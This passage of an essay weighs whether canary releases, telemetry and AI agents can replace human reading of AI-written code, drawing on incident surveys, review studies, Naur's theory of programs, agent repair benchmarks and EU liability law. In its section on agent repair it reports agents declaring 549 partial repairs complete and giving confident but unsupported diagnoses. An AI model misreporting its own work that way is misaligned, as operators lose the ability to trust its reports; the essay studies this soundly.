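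*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that another 2026 DORA publication, on the financial return from AI, models the share of changes that fail as rising from 5% to 6% after adoption. The article also gives increases of 242% in incidents per change and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These two figures match Faros's so closely that they probably come from the same data, in which case they would not be independent confirmation.

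An average can also hide large differences between companies. In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, many organisations' failure rates now move by 3 percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, says AI has amplified this volatility but did not create it. If one company's rate has fallen from 4% to 1% and another's has risen from 4% to 7%, both may have adopted AI, and the difference may come from how each checks its code.

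The most dramatic numbers come from three 2026 surveys. Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed senior engineering leaders about AI-related failures, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages*. The other two surveys are New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) and Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026).

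| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, described by Stokel-Walker | 300 leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software | 81% had an AI-linked incident in six months; 35% of AI-written code reached production before the team fully understood it | Debugging tools |
| New Relic | 200 technology leaders | 78% saw more incidents; 62% said their teams ship AI-written code without checking it line by line | Monitoring tools |
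| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related incident | Code review tools |

All three record opinions, and each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem it describes. The headline figures would also be high even if AI-written code were no worse than other code. Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-written changes in six months, and two in 1,000 cause an outage, which is the overall rate at Meta. The chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.998^1,000, or 86%, higher than the 81% in Undo's survey. To assess the risk, we would need the number of incidents per change for both AI-written and human-written code.

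The 35% figure is more relevant to unread code, but it is managers' estimate of what other people understood, and someone can read code without fully understanding it. According to Faros, 94% of the leaders in New Relic's survey rated AI-written code above human-written code at review, even though most also reported more incidents.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Even people with access to the details of an incident can find it hard to tell whether AI caused it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages, and that an internal briefing had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor. Amazon publicly disputed this, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

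Much of the dispute depends on what counts as AI involvement in an incident. An engineer who follows bad advice from a chatbot can cause an outage without using any AI-written code. A manager answering Qodo's survey might count that as an AI-related incident, while Amazon's statement about AI-written code would not cover it. Even when a fault in AI-written code is confirmed, we can't use it to judge the effect of human reading unless we know whether anyone read the code.

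### How many defects do readers catch?

Skipping human reading lets through only the extra defects that a reader would have caught, and human readers miss many. The figures most favourable to human reading come from formal inspections, in which several people study the code separately and then go through it together. Michael Fagan, who developed the method at IBM, reported in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976) that inspections found 82% of the errors in one program.

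Ordinary review is much quicker and finds less. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) collects estimates, many of them by the software researcher Capers Jones, of the share of defects that each method finds:

| Method | Typical share found | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Informal code review | 25% | 20–35% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 45–70% |
| Unit tests | 30% | 15–50% |
| Trial release at more than 1,000 sites | 75% | 60–85% |

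These figures describe code that people wrote decades ago, and the total number of defects is always an estimate because some are never found. Of these methods, a trial release at 1,000 sites most closely resembles finding errors in production. It also finds the most defects, but only by exposing users to them.

For a team with a staged rollout, the value of human reading depends on which defects the reader finds. Suppose 100 defects get past the tests and the rollout reveals 75 of them while the damage is small. A reader who catches a random 25% of the 100 would stop only about 6 of the 25 that the rollout misses. That number could be much higher if the reader is especially good at noticing latent and silent faults, such as a missing limit or a misread discount policy, or close to zero if the reader mostly notices mistakes that would crash the canary anyway. The old estimates don't distinguish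 these cases.

Newer research describes what reviewers write about. In the Microsoft study that Osmani cites, 14% of review comments concerned defects. Maddila and colleagues classified 44.4% of the human comments in their sample from Meta as about correctness and reliability, and another 19.1% as about security. Their sample included only comments that led to a code change, which probably explains much of the difference. None of these figures measures how many defects the reviewers missed.

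Faros says it ran an AI reviewer on 28 changes that people had already approved and merged, and the reviewer reported critical findings for every one. Some of those findings may have been false alarms, but the result fits older evidence that many faults remain after human reviewers approve code.

### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure the value of reading is to assign it at random. For each change that has passed its pre-merge tests and could safely be undone, the online shop could toss a coin to decide whether an engineer who knows the code reads every changed line before the merge or nobody reads it. All the changes then go through the same canary, with the same metrics, stages and bake times. Someone who doesn't know which changes were read counts the failures for at least several months, so that some latent faults have time to appear, and also checks for silent faults such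 as wrong prices.

The main obstacle to answering this question is sample size. If two in 1,000 changes that a person has read cause an outage, the formula used earlier for canaries shows that each group needs about 11,700 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate among unread changes. The shop makes 20 changes a day, so it would need more than three years to fill both groups. It could get an answer sooner by counting all defects instead of only outages, or by pooling its results with other companies.

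Meta is large enough to run the experiment even on RADAR's low-risk changes. If about 0.004% of those changes cause outages, a fiftieth of the usual rate, detecting a doubling would take about 590,000 changes per group. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day and recently approved about 60% of them. At 15,000 approved changes a day, Meta could fill both groups in about 11 weeks, but human reviewers would have to read half of the changes, which RADAR would otherwise approve without them.

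An easier method would be to compare failures among changes just below and just above the existing risk limit. A change at the 49th percentile of risk can skip human review, while a nearly identical one at the 51st goes to a person. The comparison would therefore remove most of the selection problem, provided that developers don't adjust their changes to get under the limit. The result would apply only to changes near the limit.

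Randomly assigning individual changes to be read or left unread may understate the value of reading. An engineer who reads one change learns about the surrounding code and may then give better instructions for the next change, even if nobody reads that one, so the unread group could benefit from reading done in the other group. Assigning whole teams or separate parts of the program to one condition for several months would reduce this problem, but a clear answer would require more changes because teams differ in many other ways.

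A company that doesn't want to leave extra code unread could instead have engineers read a random sample of changes already merged unread. Before seeing any production data, they would write down every fault they noticed, and the company would repair the serious ones at once. For the rest, it could later compare their notes with the faults revealed by the rollout and telemetry. That would show how many faults the readers found that production had not exposed, and how many they missed.

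## Who repairs a failure in code that nobody understands?

Recovery from a failure has four parts: detecting that something is wrong, containing the damage, diagnosing the cause, and repairing the fault and anything it damaged. A team can often detect and contain a failure without understanding the code, but to diagnose it, some person or program has to work out how the code behaves.

According to a post on New Relic's blog, an engineer handling an outage has probably neither written nor read the code that triggered it, and this is true by definition for code that no human has read.

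### Two failures in the discount code

Suppose the online shop turns on its new discount calculation for 1% of customers, and an automated test purchase costs €52 instead of €54. The engineer on duty turns off the feature flag, and every customer goes back to the old calculation. She needs to know which change the shop was releasing but not how it works, so the diagnosis can wait until morning. Even if the fault had lasted a whole day, only about 50 customers in the canary would have combined both discounts, at a cost of €100.

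Another fault may leave the shop with no safe version to return to. The shop used to store one discount per order. It now stores two, and an agent wrote a script to fill in the new fields for past orders. Under the old policy, a member who bought an €80 basket with a €20 coupon received only the coupon discount and paid €60. The script correctly recorded €20 for the coupon, but it also recorded a 10% membership discount of €8 that the customer never received. When the customer returned the goods months later under a one-year guarantee, the refund program subtracted both discounts and paid back €52 instead of €60.

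By now the shop has deleted the old field, so the earlier version of the program cannot run, and the shop's backups go back only 30 days. It can still contain the failure by pausing automatic refunds on old orders and having staff look up what each customer paid. Before it resumes automatic refunds, it needs to find the cause. The stored records are a likelier cause than the calculation, because a test purchase still costs €54 and refunds are wrong only for orders placed before the change. Anyone who remembers the fault in the order of the discounts may still blame the calculation, because that fault would also make a new order cost €52. To repair the failure, the shop has to correct the stored records from the card processor's list of payments and send customers the missing €8.

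*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in several thousand incidents in Meta's recommendation systems. Engineers ended some by reverting a change or redirecting traffic, while others required repairing data and running checks across several services. Median recovery times varied more than tenfold. Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 lasted so long partly because engineers could not quickly roll back the faulty change.

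### Naur's argument

To explain the wrong refund, someone had to know that members once received only the larger discount. The program no longer contains that rule, because the shop deleted the old calculation along with its flag. Naur argues in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important knowledge about a program is in the minds of the people who built it. He calls this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

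According to Naur, a programmer with the theory knows three things that go beyond the documents:

- how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, such as a discount policy
- why each part is the way it is
- how to fit a new demand into the existing design

He thinks no document can fully convey this knowledge, because it depends on recognising that one situation resembles another. People cannot write rules for doing this, any more than they can for recognising a face.

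Naur supports the argument with two cases. In the first, a team extended another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The new team had the full source code, extensive documentation and access to the original programmers. In several major instances it still proposed additions that ignored the compiler's design and would have ruined it, and the original programmers spotted the problem instantly. In the second case, which bears directly on repair, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The company's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system for years and relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code. Customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance, yet regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders cleared up easily.

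In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently. He considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documentation alone. By this definition, a program that agents wrote and nobody read was never alive, although the people who wrote its specification may hold part of the theory.

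The two cases come from his own experience or that of people he knew. They make it plausible that recovery is slow and that the new theory may not match the code, but they cannot establish that recovery is impossible.

### Do people understand code they delegated?

If Naur is right, people who leave the writing to an AI should understand the result less well. Several experiments have tested this.

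In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and developers three small programming tasks. Each person solved one alone, solved another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

| Code | Errors found | Adjusted time per error |
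|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Results for code people wrote and code they produced with AI differ only modestly, and the difference in time is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). Unread code is more like the code in the last row, where people took 2.7 times as long per error as they did with their own code. They also wrongly marked more places as errors, with 12.7% of their marks being false, compared with 2.4% in their own code.

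Delegation still saved time overall. Participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with the chatbot, and they took only about two minutes longer to search the unfamiliar program than to search their own. But each task was a single short function. A fault like the wrong refund involves several programs and a database, so the search could take far longer.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Each student built a small web game and then answered questions about their own code. The agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which would put its average member below about 79% of the chatbot group. The students then extended their games without the agent. The agent group started this stage with better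 code but understood it less, and finished with little advantage.

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI did not finish the learning task significantly faster, and scored 17% lower on a later test without it (0.738 standard deviations, p = 0.010). The lowest scores came from developers who delegated the work to the AI.

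Other results are less clear. Oertel and colleagues cite two small experiments (15 and 21 participants) that found no major difference in understanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-participant trial, not specifically about coding, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain went to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. How people use AI therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they use it.

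*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers, and 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not explain afterwards. People in the laboratory experiments had at least handled the code, so the effect of never looking at it is probably larger.

### Can an AI supply the missing understanding?

An AI agent can read a whole program and its history in minutes, run the program, and repeat this for every failure, so perhaps nobody needs to hold the theory of the program between failures. Naur's argument does not rule this out. He denied that people could write the theory down as rules, but a language model learns from examples as well as from written rules.

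If the reply is right, agents should be able to diagnose failures in systems they did not build. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) provides a baseline from May. Since then, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has tested diagnosis from recorded telemetry. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) and *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) have tested repair in running systems. Ghosh and colleagues report on real incidents.

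| Study | Task | Success | Models or system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | Find the cause of a Kubernetes incident | Below 50% | Leading models of May 2026 |
| Bi and colleagues | Name the faulty component from recorded telemetry | 74–87% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
| Fu and colleagues | Diagnose and repair a running application within an hour | 64.3% at best | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 |
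| Tian and colleagues | Handle about 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 2.3% repaired in time, at best | GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.5, September 2026 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Find the exact cause of a real incident at Meta | 45% | Meta's own agent system, October 2026 |

The highest scores are for naming the faulty component, which is the easiest task because an agent can do it without explaining what is wrong. Even at this task, the best method without a language model scored only 39% on the same 90 cases. Bi and colleagues excluded cases if neither an AI judge nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the telemetry. That makes the test fair but leaves out silent faults. The wrong refund would probably have been excluded, because the refund program ran normally.

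Repair is harder than diagnosis. In Fu and colleagues' trials, agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, yet 41% of those attempts failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often leaving duplicated records or a backlog. In most of the others, the agent made an unsafe change, such as raising a limit too far after setting it correctly. Agents also had trouble recognising incomplete work. In tasks with several faults, they made only part of the repair 595 times and declared 549 of those repairs complete.

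Tian and colleagues' test was deliberately severe, and it used cheaper models. Each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes, about six were active at once, and some came from code changes that had passed their tests. A fixed set of rules without AI repaired 2.4% of the faults, slightly more than the best agent. In one case an agent identified the broken service and could have contained the failure by rolling it back, but it tried three other changes first and was too late. Tian and colleagues report that leading agents had repair success rates of up to 78.5% on SREGym, a benchmark with one fault at a time.

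Few studies compare automated repair with human repair. Fu and colleagues cite a database test, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The test and its models predate August 2026, so current agents may have narrowed the gap.

In real incidents, Meta's system, Diviner, found the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It typically offered a first useful hypothesis after seven minutes. Incidents in which engineers used it took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation, but Meta did not assign the system at random, so easier incidents may account for some of the difference.

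Diviner also has human help that a team with unread code may lack. The engineers who own each service write instructions for checking it, and people review past incidents before the system learns from them. In Naur's terms, Meta gives its agents part of the builders' theory. Those instructions would be hard to write for a service that nobody understands.

A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a plausible but unsupported answer from an agent can divert engineers, who would have kept investigating if the agent had reported no answer. Stokel-Walker reports that 93% of engineering leaders in Undo's survey said an AI hallucination, a confident but false statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis. Like the survey's other figures, this is a measure of opinion, not an error rate.

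A team that cannot judge an agent's explanation of a failure from the code can test it by asking the agent for a prediction. If the agent blames the discount calculation for the €52 refund, it should predict that a new test purchase will also cost €52. If the purchase costs €54 instead, the team can reject the explanation.

### What the code does not contain

Even an agent that understands every line of code may not know what state the system is in. *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) bases this argument on the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who treats accidents as failures of control. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its own model of the system's current state and takes unsafe actions when that model is incomplete or wrong.

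Beckett argues that no single artifact fully captures the state of a production system. A database may be halfway through a format change while a feature flag is on for half the users and someone has just redirected traffic. Dashboards show part of this state, but other parts depend on decisions people made minutes earlier or appear only in how the system behaves.

His example is a 2017 outage of S3, Amazon's storage service. An operator was following a written procedure to remove a few servers from a system that S3's billing used, but mistyped the command and removed many more. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers and needed a full restart, which took hours because nobody had restarted them at that scale for years. Reading the procedure would not have revealed any of this. Similarly, the shop's mistaken €8 was in its database, so an agent that read only the current refund program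 would have found nothing wrong.

This argument applies to people as much as to AI, and it is mainly a reason to give any investigator access to live data, current settings and a record of recent decisions. Beckett also claims that developers cannot train AI models for this work as they did for coding, because they have no inexpensive, automatic way to score a decision in production. The newer benchmarks by Fu and colleagues and by Tian and colleagues weaken that claim because they automatically score repairs to running systems, and Tian and colleagues suggest using their measures for training. However, the test systems in both benchmarks are much simpler than Amazon's and have no real customers.

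### Replacing the code instead of repairing it

When code takes little effort to produce and failures are slow to diagnose, a team may prefer to have an agent rewrite the faulty part. Naur similarly thought that a new team taking over a dead program should usually discard the old text and solve the problem afresh, which would cost no more than reviving the program and would probably produce a better one. But he expected the new programmers to build a theory of the program as they worked. If an agent writes the replacement and nobody reads it, the team understands no more than it did before.

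Regeneration works best for a small part whose behaviour the team can state completely. For the discount calculation, the shop could give an agent a list of baskets with their correct prices, including one with a €50 coupon. It could then run the new version in a dark launch and compare its prices with the old version's on real orders.

Rewriting the refund program would not fix the refunds, because the new program would read the same wrong records and pay back €52. An agent told only that this customer should have received €60 might make the program ignore membership discounts in every refund. This customer would then get the right amount, but a later customer who had paid €54 would also get €60. Six people told Oertel and colleagues that they got stuck in a loop of pasting in an error message, receiving new code and seeing it fail again. They ended up with neither a working program nor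 a better understanding of the problem.

A rewrite can also lose behaviour that nobody has written down. Suppose the old discount code handles 40 unusual cases correctly, such as coupon codes with a stray space, and tests cover 30 of them. If the new version has an 80% chance of getting each of the other ten right, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 11% (0.8¹⁰). The shop can reduce this risk by turning every past failure into a test, but this won't produce tests for cases that the old code always handled correctly. The new version also lacks the old one's record of running well.

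The faulty code is evidence about other faults. The agent that misread the old discount policy may have made the same mistake in another script, perhaps one that filled in members' loyalty points. If the shop replaces the code without keeping the old version, its logs and a copy of the damaged records, it may have no way to know what else to check.

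## When is finding errors in production an acceptable substitute for understanding code first?

Slow diagnosis is one drawback of running code that nobody understands, but for some software it is acceptable. If faults appear within hours, do little harm and are easy to undo, a canary release with quick rollback may protect users as well as having someone read the code first. Relying on production is not enough when faults stay hidden for weeks or do irreversible harm. It also doesn't settle whether users agreed to the risk or who is responsible for the result.

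### The case for substitution

The argument has four premises:

1. Reading code misses many faults.
2. Only production shows how a program behaves in real use.
3. A team can keep the number of people exposed to a new version small.
4. A team can reverse the errors it finds.

In *We're all bad at writing software*, Rašić (2026) trusts neither language models nor people to write good code. He writes that reading 2,000 lines of a book is a pleasant way to spend an afternoon, but reading 2,000 lines of code is exhausting, and readers are almost certain to miss something. He thinks correct software comes from good practice, such as exhaustive testing, rather than from brilliant programmers.

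The case for finding errors in production comes largely from people who sell tools for it. Harness, which sells feature flags and release monitoring, argues in *With AI, The Proof Is in Production* (2026) that teams should design releases on the assumption that review is imperfect. It recommends putting each feature behind a flag, showing it to a few users and using the measurements to decide whether to release it more widely. Ben Sigelman, who co-created the telemetry standard OpenTelemetry and co-founded a monitoring company, argues in RunLLM's *The Code Nobody Read Is Already in Production* that nobody can know whether software is viable until it has handled the production workload. He expects many companies to be running several differently written versions of the same program side by side within two years.

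Hardly anyone argues that staged rollout and telemetry alone can replace reading code. Neither Harness nor Sigelman recommends giving up review. Harness tells teams to keep reviewing and testing, and Sigelman calls the growth of unreviewed code a "full-on crisis". McCarthy's team at StrongDM and Robert C. Martin stopped reading the code, but they relied mainly on checks before release.

### Testing the premises

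**Reading misses many faults.** Informal review typically finds about a quarter of defects. In October 2026 Seemann concluded that AI-based development doesn't have to be perfect, only better than development by people, a common argument about self-driving cars too. He does not claim that it is better yet.

The record of human programmers is a fair standard, but teams that read their code can run canary releases too, so the relevant comparison is between staged rollouts with and without reading. Average defect rates can also hide how faults cluster. Programmers at different companies make different mistakes, but companies that all use the same model may ship the same mistake in the same month. Insurers call this accumulation, and Charpentier (2026) discusses it in *Vibe Coding and the Next Silent Cyber Risk* as a concern for companies that insure users of AI-written code.

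A canary also can't replace the teaching and sharing of knowledge that happen during review.

Only production shows how code really behaves, which is a good reason to test there but not a reason to skip other checks. Production reveals a fault only after the conditions that trigger it have occurred, and only to a team that measures the right thing.

**Exposure can stay small** if a fault appears while the rollout is still narrow. The Windows fix behind Microsoft's email outage had run worldwide for more than three months before it caused trouble. A small share can also be a lot of people, since 1% of the online shop's customers is 10,000 a day.

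**Errors are reversible.** Seemann's examples of benign errors include a traffic signal stuck at red. Repairing the signal does not undo the delay to an ambulance that waited there. Whether an error is reversible depends partly on what people did because of it, which the team that released the code may never learn.

### How much harm does a fault do?

A simple model shows when these limits matter:

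faulty uses = traffic × exposed share × fault rate × hours until reversal

Suppose a service handles 100,000 uses an hour and a new version gets 1% of them wrong. If 5% of users have the new version and the team rolls it back after half an hour, the fault affects 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 25 uses. If all users have the new version and nobody notices the fault for three weeks (504 hours), it affects 504,000 uses.

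The second figure is 20,160 times the first. Wider exposure accounts for a factor of 20, and slower detection for a factor of 1,008. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and 2% of them contain a fault like this, or 146 faults a year. If the canary catches 145 of them within half an hour, those 145 affect 3,625 uses in total. The one it misses for three weeks would account for more than 99% of the year's faulty uses. Shrinking the canary from 5% to 1% would hardly change the total, but finding the silent fault after one week instead of three would prevent 336,000 faulty uses.

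The total harm is the number of faulty uses times the harm per use, and the lasting harm is the share of that total that nobody can undo. A team can then compare the harm with the cost of reading. Suppose reading a change takes €50 of an engineer's time, 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and the reader catches a quarter of those. Reading then prevents a serious fault in 0.5% of changes (0.02 × 0.25), so it pays for itself if such a fault would do more than €10,000 of harm on average (50 / 0.005). This calculation slightly understates the value of reading because it ignores what the reader learns.

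The table applies the model to three products, with invented figures.

| | Recommendation page | Payroll calculation | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 100,000 page views an hour | 100,000 payslips a month | 10,000 doses an hour |
| Fault rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fault caught in the canary | 25 poor recommendations | 50 wrong payslips | 1 wrong dose |
| Fault missed after full release | 504,000 in three weeks | 1,000 a month | 5,040 in three weeks |
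| Harm per faulty use | 1 cent of lost profit | €30 to correct | Possibly a death |
| Share nobody can undo | Almost none | 5% | Up to 100% |

The recommendation page is the strongest case for finding errors in production instead of understanding the code first. Even a fault that runs for three weeks costs only about €5,000, which is below the threshold for reading the code. This assumes that a poor recommendation is merely unhelpful. If the page started showing one customer's purchases to another, the harm per use would be much greater and irreversible.

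The payroll calculation is harder to judge. It runs once a month, so all 5,000 payslips in a 5% canary are finished before anyone can react, and 50 are wrong. Correcting them costs €1,500, but a missed fault costs €30,000 in the first month. On these figures, reading the code is worthwhile if more than about 30% of serious faults would get past the canary. Back pay would not fully compensate everyone. If 5% of underpaid employees suffer a lasting loss, such as a missed rent payment that ends a tenancy, a missed fault does lasting harm to 50 people a month.

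Payroll is calculated before it is paid, so the company can run the new calculation as a dark launch and hold the payments until someone has examined the differences between the old and new results. But when a new tax rule is supposed to change every payslip, someone who understands the rule has to decide whether the differences are right.

**The infusion pump**, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream, is the clearest case where finding errors in production is not an acceptable substitute for understanding the code first. In the table, only 1% of pumps have the new version, and hospital staff notice the problem within ten hours. The canary has worked well, but one patient has received a wrong dose and may die. Even a canary that found no errors would not show that the new version is safe, because demonstrating a very low failure rate takes so much running time. Reading the code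 would not be enough on its own. Seemann cites the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that gave patients deadly overdoses because of a race condition in code that people had written.

The model uses a fixed fault rate, which is wrong for security holes, because an attacker who finds one can exploit it as often as they like. For code that controls logins or permissions, a low fault rate in the canary is therefore almost no evidence that the code is secure.

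### Risks that users did not accept

Customers in a canary group are testing software without having agreed to. With 20 releases a day and a new random 1% of customers each time, the average customer would be in a canary group about once every five days.

The usual defence is that any release exposes people to unknown faults, and without a canary release everyone would be exposed at once. This justifies canaries better than it justifies skipping reading, because a company that stops reading its code saves the money it would have spent on checking, while its customers bear the extra faults. Customers may get lower prices or quicker improvements in return, but nobody has asked them whether the exchange is worth it.

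Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that owning software depends on understanding it, and that people cannot hand that understanding over to AI. He still accepts three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: proofs of concept, personal software and cyberattacks. With personal software, the person who skips the reading also bears the risk, so consent is not a problem. An attacker can skip the reading because the risk falls on others. A company with paying customers is between these two cases, since both it and its customers bear some of the risk.

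The company could ask for volunteers for the first ring. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical users, so the company would still need a random canary afterwards, but by then the volunteers might have exposed the worst faults. Not everyone who bears the risk can volunteer, because employees don't choose their employer's payroll software and patients don't choose the hospital's pumps.

Even the employer or hospital may be unable to give informed consent. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes a hypothetical customer asking how StrongDM's software was built. The truthful answer would be that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against replicas of outside services, and the satisfaction scores were high enough. But no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and no audit method covers this way of working, so the customer would have no way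 to judge that answer.

A general warning doesn't solve the problem. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. The case concerned published statements, not faulty programs, but it suggests that courts may be unwilling to let companies leave checking to the public.

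### Who explains the failure, and who pays?

The Stanford Law School essay asks who would be liable if unread code in a security product failed: the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model, or the company that sold the product. It notes that companies still sell such software under the same "as is" disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed every line. A confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores or test coverage, but according to the essay, none had. The main concern it raises is that nobody will know why the code failed, even if agents write better code than people do.

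When code that nobody has read fails, it is probably easier to find someone to hold liable than someone who can explain the failure. Seemann expects courts to look for a person who signed off on the release, however the company produced the code. His earlier post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), cites James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. Liang knowingly helped cheat emissions tests, so his case is weak evidence about honest mistakes in unread code.

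Seemann's two claims, that AI only has to beat the human record and that liability still falls on people, can conflict. Suppose an engineer used to read and approve three changes a day, of which 0.2% later caused serious harm. That is about two serious failures a year. With agents, the engineer approves 20 unread changes a day, and the rate falls to 0.1%. The new process beats the human record per change, but the engineer is now responsible for about seven serious failures a year.

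Seemann predicts that people will take the risk anyway. He compares them to drivers in Denmark, where authorities provisionally approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, provided that the driver remains responsible.

A company can at least keep a record of its decisions, even if no one reads the code. According to Charpentier, an insurer may want to know who specified a function, who generated the code, who reviewed it, who approved its deployment, and whether the company can reconstruct all this after a loss. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, likewise regard traceability, logging, limited permissions and human approval as prerequisites for using agents on production software. They present a conceptual framework and one exploratory case study, and don't measure how well these controls work. Such a record would show who approved the shop's refund script,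 but not why the script added a discount that the customer never received.

### Where law and practice draw the line

Aviation and medicine base their requirements on how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, has five levels. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could cause a crash, and none at level E, where a failure would not affect safety. The top three levels require checks that the source code matches its detailed requirements. A tool can do some of this checking, but the developer must first show that the tool is reliable. The standard also requires developers to deal with code that no requirement explains. A similar rule would have made Knight Capital remove Power Peg or show that nothing could start it by accident.

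The international standard IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, sorts medical device software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. If a failure could cause injury, the manufacturer must verify each software unit by review or testing. If it could cause death or serious injury, the manufacturer must also write a detailed design for each unit. The standard doesn't strictly require a person to read every line, but it doesn't allow a canary release to replace checks before use.

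The EU's new product liability rules, by contrast, assign the cost of harm without prescribing how to develop software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if customers use it as a cloud service. An older product can come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

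The directive takes effect through national laws, and not all of them are ready. Germany adopted its law on 8 October 2026, but as of 4 December the Austrian government still had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if its engineers read every line. Several provisions nevertheless matter for unread code:

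- A manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", so a company can't escape liability by having agents write the code.
- The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Its own ignorance doesn't count, so "nobody read it" would be no defence.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
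- Contracts cannot exclude this liability towards injured people, which makes "as is" clauses useless against their claims.
- Releasing an update is not in itself proof that the earlier version was defective, so a company can repair a fault without automatically admitting liability.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a faulty pump could claim under it, but an underpaid employee would have to rely on employment or contract law. Claims generally remain possible for ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have little evidence to defend itself.

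Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or of a severe security incident. A full notification is due within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). These duties also cover products already on the market. The act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. A company whose staff have never read the code will have to investigate it under the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines.

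A separate EU directive on AI liability is less likely to appear soon because the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right said existing law was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Middle courses

Teams can compromise by reading only the riskiest changes. At Meta, the riskiest 10% of changes cause more than 40% of outages. If a quick review of every change would prevent 25% of outages, a quick review of only the riskiest tenth would prevent about 10%. The team could use some of the time it saves to formally inspect those changes instead. Formal inspection typically finds 60% of defects, so it would prevent about 24% of outages (0.4 × 0.6), almost as many as a quick review of everything. This assumes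 that the old estimates of defects found also apply to outages, which nobody has shown.

Reading less may also help reviewers stay attentive. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented on fewer over time. In Agarwal and colleagues' own data, however, projects reviewed a growing share of agents' work.

Selective reading relies on the team to recognise which changes are risky. A risk score trained on past outages tends to rate changes as riskier if they resemble those outages, and may miss silent faults that nobody recorded. The shop could therefore add a fixed list of areas where someone always reads the changes, such as payments, refunds, logins, personal data and anything that deletes records.

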